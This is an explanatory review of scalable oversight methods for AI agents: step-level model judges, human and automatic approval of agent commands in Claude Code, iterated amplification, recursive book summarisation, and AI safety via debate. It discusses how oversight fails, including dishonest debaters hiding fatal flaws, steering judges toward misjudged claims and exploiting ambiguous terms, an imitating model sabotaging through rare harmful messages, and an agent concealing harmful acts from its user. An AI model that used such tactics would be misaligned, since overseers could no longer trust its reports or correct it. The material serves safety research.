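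None of the 190 effects remained statistically significant after a correction for testing so many at once. Before the correction, 5.3% were significant, about the 5% expected by chance alone.

Eight attempts are very few for this purpose. If one action leads to success half the time and another 70% of the time, the standard error of the measured difference is about 24 percentage points, larger than the 20-point difference itself. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 180 attempts with each action. The researchers doubt that more attempts would solve the whole problem, because the variation in results between attempts depended mainly on the task and hardly at all on the step's position. They couldn't find an affordable way to identify which single actions mattered, but they don't claim that single actions never do.

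Their other experiment tested model judges and didn't require knowing the true effect of any action. The researchers gave the same judge the same instructions and 70 runs, changing only whether it could see the steps after the one it was scoring. With those later steps visible, it blamed a later step in 59 runs and the same step in 10. On average, the blame moved by more than half the length of the run. Two other judge models showed the same shift on the 23 runs that all three judged.

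When the main judge could see the whole run, it picked a step that opened or revealed one of the right files in 90% of runs, although such steps made up only 41% of all steps. He et al. conclude that these judges select steps that are relevant to the answer, which may not be the ones that changed the outcome. One of the two other judges did not clearly show this pattern, so it seems to depend more on the model than the shift towards later steps does.

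Collider bias would shift the blame to later steps, as happened here, but the shift doesn't prove that the later verdicts were wrong. If an agent opens the right file and then leaves it out of its answer, the last step is at fault. Nobody could tell from the reruns which steps mattered, so the reruns couldn't be used to check the judges.

The success of hindsight ratings in the household tasks need not contradict the results of He and colleagues, because the two teams wanted different things from the judge. Someone investigating a failed run wants to know what caused that particular failure, while a developer training an agent needs ratings that are useful on average over thousands of runs. He and colleagues accept that information from later steps can be suitable for training.

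A bias that always points the same way doesn't average out, though. If a judge kept crediting later steps for what early preparation achieved, the agent would learn to neglect preparation. This doesn't appear to have happened in the household experiment. The agent trained on hindsight ratings of usefulness did especially well on tasks that required it to heat, clean or cool something first, completing 86.8% of them. The agents trained on the other three kinds of rating completed between 6.9 and 16.2 percentage points fewer.

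### A judge who never learns the outcome

A developer can also withhold the outcome from the judge, the reverse of training on simulated outcomes. Chen, Liang and colleagues do this in EvoForesight, a system whose agents forecast news events (*Evolving with Open Worlds*, 2026). These agents also work through many steps of searching, reading and checking, though they don't write software. A separate module, Athena, evaluates their work and uses it to improve them.

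Several judge models separately score each step from 1 to 5 on multiple criteria, and the system uses the median. Each judge sees the question, the earlier context, the step's instructions and its output, and must support every score with specific content from the step. It must not guess the true outcome or credit the step for work that was already in the instructions. If it reports a major fault, it must give a score of 3 or less on a related criterion. The scheduler, the agent that hands out the work, is the only agent whose decisions are judged together instead of step by step.

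Judges do not see the outcome because a forecast can turn out right despite poor reasoning or wrong despite good reasoning. If an agent correctly gives an election favourite a 70% chance of winning, the favourite still has a 30% chance of losing, and a judge who knew of the loss might blame the agent's research.

Athena turns the judge's findings into written advice, which the agents receive with later questions. The agents' average squared error on probability forecasts was 0.135 without advice and 0.122 with advice from 262 trajectories. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hiding the outcome. Other parts of Athena do use outcomes. One trains the forecasting model on whether its predictions came true, and another uses the agents' errors to make later questions harder.

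A judge of this kind can find a misread source or a missing check, but not a mistake that shows up only in the result. It also has to be able to recognise good research. Chen and colleagues test the judge by the quality of later forecasts, not by comparing its scores with those of human experts.

### People who approve commands one at a time

Programmers who work with agents have the harder job of judging an action before it happens. Before August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, by default asked its user for permission to run a command or change a file. *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

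Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate means many users click without reading. The rate alone can't show this, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, and someone who never reads them approves 100%.

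In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on programming tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and they had no project of their own to lose. Programmers might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automatic check, so an independent replication would be valuable. But the testers did so poorly that real users could do several times better and still miss many dangerous commands.

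The danger was plain from the text of the command, so these errors have little to do with foresight. People apparently weren't paying attention. The study doesn't show how well they would judge commands whose harm depends on what the agent does next, but it's hard to see why they would do better.

People seem to pay more attention to larger steps. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may reject many of these because they want something different, not because they see a danger, but they must at least have read them. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' advice to choose the largest step that people can evaluate accurately, although an approved plan can still lead to unsafe commands.

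Many users let agents act without asking permission. By June 2026, almost half of the active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Developers who rely on human approval should therefore also measure how often users give it.

Anthropic now uses a model judge as the default automatic check on most of its plans. The judge reviews each action before it runs and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns decisions to the user. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, regardless of session length. That comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the judge blocks safe ones.

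Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users weren't assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

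Even when the future isn't the main problem, a judge may need more facts about the present, much like Christiano's overseer, who needs to know what the agent knows. Programmers use a tool called git to record versions of their work, and one git command discards every change since the last recorded version. The command is harmless if there are no such changes, but otherwise it can destroy a day's work. Anthropic now gives the check information about whether there are unrecorded changes, and about whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination.

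Users' answers to permission requests determine whether a command runs, but a developer could also be tempted to train an agent on them. With approval at 97%, the answers would contain little information about which commands are good. If users behaved like the testers, they would also approve a dangerous command 86% of the time, so training would do little to discourage an agent from using dangerous commands it found useful.

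Someone who approves commands one at a time can also miss harm that several commands cause together. An agent might copy a customer list into a folder as a backup and, forty commands later, publish the folder as a demonstration. A programmer who doesn't remember the first command may see nothing wrong with the request to publish. For this reason, some developers now review whole sequences of actions.

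## Splitting a question among people who each see one part

Reviewing everything an agent did can take more time than one person has. Iterated amplification, another of Paul Christiano's proposals, divides such a job into many small pieces. A person answers a hard question by passing smaller questions to copies of a model, a developer trains the model on the answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Nobody has to understand the whole job, and most arguments about the method concern whether that is safe.

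### How the cycle works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training method in which a person receives a question and asks a smaller question whose answer would help. A copy of the model being trained answers it. She reads the answer, asks another small question, and after a fixed number of these writes her own answer to the original question. From many original questions paired with her final answers, the model learns to give her answer directly. Because people are slow, a second model learns to imitate her choices and produces most of the training data.

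At first the model answers at random, so the person can only handle questions she can answer alone. Once the model has learned those, she can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones the model knows, and then the model learns the harder ones too. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an enormous team, though no such team ever exists, because each round adds only one level of splitting. With three sub-questions per person, a team with ten levels of splitting would have 59,049 people at the bottom.

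The person chooses a sub-question before she knows whether its answer will be useful, then decides how much weight to give each answer. She gets no feedback from outside the process on whether either judgement is right.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because the model learns to copy what the person and her helpers produce. A developer could also have them score the model's answers and train it to score highly. Christiano and his co-authors expect many applications to need this, but training would then reward any answer that the person and her helpers overrate.

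### One question at two levels

In the paper's main example, a city compares two designs for a public transport system. People may judge the designs poorly, and data on real outcomes takes ten years to collect. The person at the top might ask about the usefulness, cost and risks of each design, and the people who receive those questions would split them further.

Suppose the designs are a tramway and a busway. Leaving risk aside, the answers might look like this, in millions of dollars:

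| Level | Question | Tramway | Busway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Cost to build | 500 | 250 |
| Second | Cost to maintain, per year | 10 | 15 |
| First | Total cost over 30 years | 800 | 700 |
| First | Total benefit over 30 years | 1,100 | 900 |
| Top | Benefit minus cost | 300 | 200 |

The person with the cost question asks what each design costs to build and to maintain, adds the two figures for each, and passes up the totals, 800 and 700. The person at the top subtracts these from the benefits and recommends the tramway. After training, the model can answer the cost question directly, so in the next round the same tree can support a harder question at the top, such as how the city should spend its whole transport budget.

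Suppose that 5 of the 15 million a year is spent on a road that the city will maintain whichever design it chooses. The worker who gave the figure of 15 answered the question correctly as worded. But the comparison should have used 10, which lowers the busway's total cost to 550 and raises its net benefit to 350, so the city should have chosen the busway. Nobody could have found the mistake in her own part of the work, because the worker who knew about the road didn't know about the comparison, and the person making the comparison saw only the number 700.

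A good split can include a question about how the parts interact, though someone has to think of asking it. In its announcement of the method, OpenAI splits the defence of a computer network into questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how these attacks might combine.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. They replaced the person with a program that always split the questions correctly. The model learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can split real problems.

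### How errors add up

If each of 100 independent judgements has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A developer can reduce this by asking three people each question and taking the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are, which has a probability of

3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of at least one wrong majority in 100 questions is then about 3%, at the price of 300 judgements instead of 100.

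One error doesn't always spoil the final answer. If somebody estimates the busway's construction cost at 252 million instead of 250 million, the recommendation stays the same. Errors do more damage when each answer depends on the one before. In another of the artificial tasks, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new place, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after many moves. For 32 moves, the program gets the model's answer for the first 16, then its answer for another 16 from there. If the model were right 99% of the time about two moves and nothing else went wrong, it would be right about 32 moves only 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, of the time.

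Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly with each level, but the model still learned the task. Training probably helps because a random mistake appears in only a few examples, so the model learns the usual answer. The model does learn a mistake if it appears in every example.

Voting has the same weakness. Suppose each person is still wrong about 1% of the time, but half of those errors come from a shared blind spot, so that everybody gives the same wrong answer on one question in 200. With three votes per question, the chance of at least one wrong majority in 100 questions is about 40%, compared with 3% if the errors were independent. With a thousand votes per question, it would still be 39%.

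In the transport example, three workers who received the same question about the busway would all answer 15. Copies of one model are especially likely to agree on a wrong answer, because they learned from the same data. It would help more to ask one worker a different question, such as how much the city's maintenance spending would rise if it built the busway. She would answer 10, and the disagreement would alert the person above her.

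### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal" with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky begins by saying that a system made of well-meaning parts can still do harm, which he expects Christiano to accept. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. Yudkowsky points out that the man couldn't use the room to order the food he likes. In the same way, good people who each work for a day and pass messages along can't steer a result that none of them understands. He calls such an organisation a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

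Christiano replies that he thinks a system becomes harmful when something in it searches hard for the wrong thing. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. The plan doesn't assume that a group of well-meaning agents will be well-meaning as a whole. He agrees that such agents can together carry out a harmful search, and that the method has failed if they do.

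In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Saunders gives an example of how this could happen. Somebody has to work out what a user wants done, and splits the question into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Two honest workers can answer these, but the first answer is only an approximation, and the second worker looks for the action that scores highest on it. That action could be one that stops the user from correcting the approximation. Christiano recommends asking what to do *given* a best guess about the user's values, which leaves the worker free to suggest checking with the user first.

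The two wordings differ only slightly, and a large tree contains thousands of splits, so the tree's safety depends heavily on whether people can recognise a dangerous question from little more than its wording.

### Workers who last a single day

Yudkowsky also doubts that short contributions can add up to deep understanding. He imagines workers who know only arithmetic in the morning, understand algebra by the evening and then stop work for good. He asks how a series of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no obvious everyday metaphor. They could follow instructions for operating a machine that understands calculus, but then their good intentions would not influence what the machine does.

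Christiano thinks that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He suggests testing simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expect different results. Christiano and colleagues add that splitting a task doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one, the model can learn from the improvement, and the next round starts from a better model. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that people can't do in parallel.

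Working in sequence still limits how much each worker can pass on. Suppose everyone works for eight hours, and each hour of new work adds 15 minutes to what all later workers have to read first. The first worker does eight hours of new work, the second six and the third four and a half. The total never exceeds 32 hours, however many workers follow. This limit doesn't apply if nobody needs to read everything, but that requires a problem that splits cleanly, and whether problems do is the point in dispute.

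Researchers have since had a similar argument about whether simulated experts who each work for three months can together match six months of one expert's work. Critics objected that some calculations can't be divided up and that the experts couldn't share enough information with each other. The researcher who proposed the scheme said he meant it as an illustration and didn't expect it to scale efficiently.

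### Copies that are not quite human

Yudkowsky likes the proposal's idea of imitating people exactly. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not whether it also does something harmful, such as making the computer's memory send out phone signals. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would write the program without adding anything harmful. He asks how quickly this assurance disappears as the copy gets worse, and thinks the answer depends on the kind of imperfection. A copy that is exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, but one that merely seems human to other people could be hiding anything that people can't detect.

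The earlier arithmetic about a 1% error rate assumes innocent mistakes, but deliberate ones can do damage at much lower rates. In Yudkowsky's example, an untrustworthy model imitates an organisation that sends a quadrillion messages. It could sabotage the result through any of a billion of them, and it replaces each of those with a harmful version with a probability of one in a million, which produces about 1,000 harmful messages. A tester who compares the model's predictions with what real people write would need about 7 million samples to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the model, and each sample takes a day of somebody's work. Christiano thinks better mathematics could reduce this to a handful of samples, although he had become pessimistic about the scheme Yudkowsky was criticising, which compares many models with each other.

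Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't realistic. He relies on informed oversight by a smarter agent, and on ways of finding the situations where a model would behave worst. He hopes these will keep imperfect copies from becoming harmful, even though the copies will still make plenty of mistakes. Proof that either method is impossible would largely convince him that his approach is doomed. He thinks even a tenfold slowdown would be almost as bad, which limits how many checks developers can add.

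### Ten words at a time

The pieces may have to be very small. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. A clever false argument or a threat might do this to a human worker. Adding workers raises the chance that one of them stops cooperating, and that worker can then pass the harmful message on. Christiano proposes breaking questions into pieces too simple to carry an attack.

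Christiano guesses that a worker is probably safe if she can only ever receive one of 100 million (10⁸) different inputs, and probably unsafe with 10³⁰. Saunders calculates that this is equivalent to about 10 words of ordinary English for the safe limit and 38 for the unsafe one. He thinks many people find amplification plausible because they imagine a worker who has between 15 minutes and a day to read whatever she likes, while Christiano's confidence rests on the worker with restricted inputs. A developer could even replace that worker with a table that lists her response to each possible input.

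In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai objects to splitting questions into such small pieces. A translator knows far more about a language than she can explain, and much of this knowledge comes to her only when she reads a whole sentence in context. Dai thinks that understanding what a user wants and leaving the user in control also depend on this kind of knowledge. Somebody who sees only fragments will take requests too literally and won't realise she has misunderstood them. In his example, a user asks an AI to make some money and it breaks into a bank, because it doesn't know that the user would object. A worker in such a system might see only the question of which accounts a password opens, and treat it as routine.

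Christiano had already accepted that his proposal replaces the original overseer with an "impoverished overseer". He replied that the bank robbery would be a failure of competence that is easy to avoid. He would worry more if the AI hid the robbery so that the user couldn't correct it. He hoped to start with workers who never do that, and expected the system to understand users better as it grew. Dai later wrote that he had misread what Christiano was promising. Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive.

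The distinction between incompetence and concealment seems sound, but it doesn't resolve the worry about workers seeing only fragments. A worker who can't tell that a password belongs to somebody else's bank account probably also can't tell when she is helping to hide something.

The system could ask outsiders for the context its workers lack. Dai sees the same dilemma there, since long conversations might corrupt the outsiders and short ones leave out too much. He also asks why a developer should use people instead of a program if the people only follow simple rules. Christiano's main answer is that such a program might be far too slow to run, and that amplification could train a model to approximate it quickly.

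Splitting a question into small pieces may not prevent attacks either. A group of workers who pass messages to each other can behave like a general-purpose computer. A malicious input could therefore act as a program for the whole group even if none of its pieces affects any single worker, and each worker would see too little to notice the attack.

### People working in fragments

Ought set out to test whether people can solve problems this way, an approach it called factored cognition. As an example, Saunders asks whether somebody can solve a problem from a mathematics textbook in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't know the material and also have only 15 minutes each with the book. At least one later critic says Ought's trials didn't work at all.

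Ought then switched to what it called factored evaluation, in which the people judge an answer instead of producing one. This may be easier, but it changes what a model learns. Instead of imitating the team's answers, as it could with factored cognition, the model learns to produce answers that the team rates highly. It can therefore be rewarded for an answer whose flaw doesn't show up in any single judge's piece. Debates between models have a similar problem with arguments whose flaw nobody can locate.

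### Summarising novels from summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, tried splitting on a real task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, or a few pages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary of the book remained, usually after four rounds.

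Human labellers wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries by the model. They compared each summary only with the text the model had been given, which above the first level consisted of other summaries, so they could judge a summary of half a novel without reading any of the novel. The researchers estimate that each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if the labellers had read the whole book.

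Training treated each summary as a separate task and passed no reward from one to another, so, as with MONA, the model couldn't increase its reward for an early summary by making a later one look good. The researchers did this because their labels were for single summaries, not as a safety measure. The drawback is that the model gets no credit for including a detail that the next level will need.

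Two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. Judged as summaries of the whole book, they also scored lower than the model's work on any single level of the task. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors building up from level to level. Training on every level did no better than training on only the first part of each book, and the researchers don't fully know why.

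Some of the errors come from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance with her, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who had read the chapter would catch the mistake, but three who had read only the passage might well all approve the summary, so a majority vote among them wouldn't help.

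Mystery novels are difficult for a different reason. The model and the labellers see summaries of earlier parts of the book but nothing from later parts, so they have to guess which details will matter. A clue has to be kept through about four rounds of summarising. If it looks minor and has a 30% chance of being kept in each round, it reaches the final summary less than 1% of the time. A slow build-up of love or resentment can also be lost, because each sign of it is too small to mention even in a chapter summary.

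Wu and colleagues considered having labellers judge each summary against the part of the book it covers, using the lower-level summaries as an aid. They didn't do this, partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, but labellers still have limited time, so they would probably open the book only when a summary looked contradictory or confusing. They could therefore miss a plausible error, such as a wrongly reported marriage proposal in a Jane Austen novel.

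## Debates in which the judge decides one disputed point

The labellers who compared summaries of novels had nobody to tell them which page of the book to check. In a debate, a second model points out what to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two models argue about a question while a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. One model wins only if the other loses, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Each challenge narrows the dispute, until the person can settle it by judging one small claim.

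### One path through the argument

Suppose someone asks two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins, and the person only has to judge whether he is right about the express service.

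The judge would probably have chosen Bali after Bob's first statement and Alaska after Alice's reply, so she shouldn't stop as soon as she feels sure. The debate ends when one model no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Neither model lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that Bali is better than Alaska. Under ideal play, the judge can also infer that there is no better objection to Bali, because Alice would have raised it.

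The logic is stricter in Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 32 primes below 128, when there are really 31. The rules require her to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 32, so at least one of them is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way:

| Disputed range | True number of primes | Alice's claim | How she splits it |
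|---|---|---|---|
| 0–127 | 31 | 32 | 18 + 14 |
| 64–127 | 13 | 14 | 7 + 7 |
| 64–95 | 6 | 7 | 4 + 3 |
| 80–95 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 2 |
| 88–95 | 1 | 2 | 2 + 0 |
| 88–91 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 90–91 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 |

After seven splits, Alice has to defend the claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13, and Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob could only have challenged true claims, and she would have won. For the primes up to a billion, about 30 splits are enough, and the judge still checks only some additions and one number.

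However, the whole result now depends on that one check. The number 91 looks prime to many people, and a judge who thinks it is prime will accept the false total. A dishonest model that can predict which small claims people get wrong therefore has an incentive to steer the debate towards them.

### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem in which a fast computer program replaces the human judge. The program's running time grows only as a power of the question's length. On its own, the program can settle only questions it can answer quickly. If a single model gives it an answer with evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With two opposing models and enough turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory,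 however long the calculation takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in Go, if the rules limit the number of moves.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take far more computation than any real machine can do, and that the judge is always right about the final claim. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy. Whether debate works in practice depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say researchers have to test in each setting.

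One proposal is to hold a separate debate about each action taken by an agent that acts in the world. This could help people who approve single commands. For example, a programmer could learn from an opposing model that the folder an agent is about to publish contains a customer list, and she would only have to open the folder to check.

Debate helps less when the models disagree about what an action will lead to. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody can reveal the coin, and nobody can reveal the future either. The models can bring up evidence the judge would have missed, but the last claim, which the judge has to decide, may still be a forecast.

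### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing how non-experts could get correct answers from experts. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this work as a continuation of the debate proposal. People played the debaters as well as the judge in debates about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

Some dishonest tactics relied on the debate narrowing to one point. A debater could make several true statements that together gave a false impression, and the opponent couldn't object to any one of them. The team therefore let debaters also dispute whether the statements supported the answer. Another tactic was to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning suited the point under dispute. When the debaters are models, the team's remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement.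 The opponent can later question this copy, which has no information about which point the debate has moved on to.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 paper on how a developer might argue that debate training is safe, warns that a debater could create ambiguity by defining the same term differently in different sub-claims. A person who judges only the last sub-claim might not notice.

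The team found no remedy for another tactic. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The debater chooses a sub-claim that would support the answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends this sub-claim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

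A simple example uses RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters may know that one of these statements is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that the test is much easier than finding factors. But as far as they could tell, every physics question they studied allowed an obfuscated argument that looks like an honest one.

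Suppose an argument has 200 steps and exactly one is false. The conclusion follows only if every step is true. If Bob doesn't know which step is false, he challenges one at random and finds the flaw 0.5% of the time. In the other 99.5% of debates, the judge sees a sound step and Alice wins. A judge who at first thought the argument had a 50% chance of being flawed should still put that chance at 49.9% after seeing one sound step.

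The judge would have to check 190 different steps to find the flaw with 95% probability. Barnes and Christiano point out that a developer who can check that many steps could ask both debaters for their complete written arguments and check everything in them, which makes the debate unnecessary.

Occasional errors by the judge make the problem worse. If she misjudges 1% of both true and false steps, an honest argument loses 1% of its debates and the flawed one loses about 1.5%. Training a model on these results would only weakly favor honest arguments.

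The judge could reject every long argument that depends on all of its steps, but honest arguments can also have this form. Barnes and Christiano drew up two partial honest arguments for comparison, and each already had more than 20 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim, and Barnes and Christiano think this is probably too much to expect. Experts often know an answer from experience, and justifying it to someone without that experience makes the argument much longer.

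In these cases the judge can accurately assess the step she is shown, but she mistakenly treats it as evidence about the other 199 steps. This problem differs from the professionals' misjudgement of Move 37, and better foresight wouldn't solve it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest model can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if its opponent uses far more. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. This requirement avoids obfuscation by giving up the gradual narrowing of the dispute that made debate attractive for very large questions.

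### Assigning probabilities to the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the narrowing but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, who splits claims into smaller ones, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each is to be true. In outline, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice receives a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
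2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false, and an agreed rule works out what this means for the claim above. Alice gains on average if Bob's new figures imply a different probability for that claim than he gave before, and she has said correctly in which direction he was wrong.
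5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that one and with higher stakes.
6. At the end, a person judges one small claim. Alice gains if she has said correctly whether Bob's probability for it was too high or too low.

Alice's reward in each round, apart from the stakes, is

direction · (outcome − Bob's probability)

where the direction is +1 if she says "too low", −1 if she says "too high" and 0 if she says "about right". The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

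Suppose Alice presents the flawed 200-step argument and, for simplicity, splits it into all 200 steps at once. Bob knows that one step is false but not which. He gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step 99.5%. These figures are consistent because he also says that exactly one step is false. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't gain on average by saying that one of his probabilities is too low. She gains 0.005 in 99.5% of cases and loses 0.995 in the other 0.5%, so her average gain is zero. Bob therefore wins without anybody finding the flaw. The judge will still probably see a sound step, but this no longer counts against Bob, because he said that the step was probably sound.

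### When small doubts can overturn the conclusion

A dishonest Bob can give the same answers when all 200 steps are true. Alice can then correctly say that any of his probabilities is too low, but she gains only 0.005, so she earns almost the same reward for a valid argument as for a flawed one.

The guarantee that an honest Alice wins therefore needs a condition called stability. Suppose somebody changes the answers to the sub-claims at random, and each answer changes with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

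probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ · ε

A small ρ means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. The argument with 200 steps has a ρ of 200, because a 0.5% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly false.

Many empirical claims are more stable. Suppose a claim about a drug depends on what most of 90 studies show, and 60 of them show that it works. Here ρ is 4. To deny the claim completely, Bob has to say that at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, he must give each a 25% chance of being wrong. An honest Alice can pick any sound study and gain 0.25, which is 50 times as much as in the other argument.

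If Alice can't find a stable way to split a true claim, she may lose even though she is right. Bob can still defeat false claims on average, so when the protocol fails, it tends to reject true claims rather than accept false ones. This makes it safer but less useful, especially for long proofs, which a single false step can invalidate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could formally check the mathematical parts of an argument, with debate used for the less precise parts.

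An honest Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim in her argument, and Bob's guarantee against false claims holds only on average over many questions. Bob's work can grow exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a split, so a real debate would have to split 200 steps in several stages. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and experiments would have to test whether ordinary training produces such a Bob. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which came from the definition of stability and has since been corrected.

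Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. If Bob shows that Alice's split is too sensitive to small errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one of her sub-claims at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that one. In the drug example, if the conclusion is false, at least 15 of the 60 studies Alice relies on don't support it, so Bob picks one of these at least a quarter of the time. If Alice says that only 50 of 99 studies support her, one error would overturn her conclusion, so Bob can object.

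This protocol's guarantees apply to every question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. But one debate is no longer enough to reliably catch a false conclusion. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds of splitting, the chance of reaching a false claim may be as low as 1 in 64, so the developer would need about 190 debates to catch one with 95% probability. Li and colleagues prove that, if a protocol's only information about human judgement comes from requested verdicts, the number of questions it needs must grow in the same way. The final claim is therefore best treated as a sample from the argument, and a single sound sample is only weak evidence that the whole argument is sound.

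### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments with people were discouraging. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that people with limited access to a text didn't answer questions about it any better when they were given counter-arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions mostly negative results when judges with no coding experience listened to models debate code. It cites the idea that debate may help only judges above a minimum level of ability, which researchers can find only by testing people.

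In other experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges did better than model judges under every procedure tested. People can also benefit from debate when they already have opinions on a subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates about COVID-19 raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while accuracy fell by 1.3% when a single model argued for one side. Model judges did better than people here, with 78.5% accuracy after a debate compared with 70.1%.

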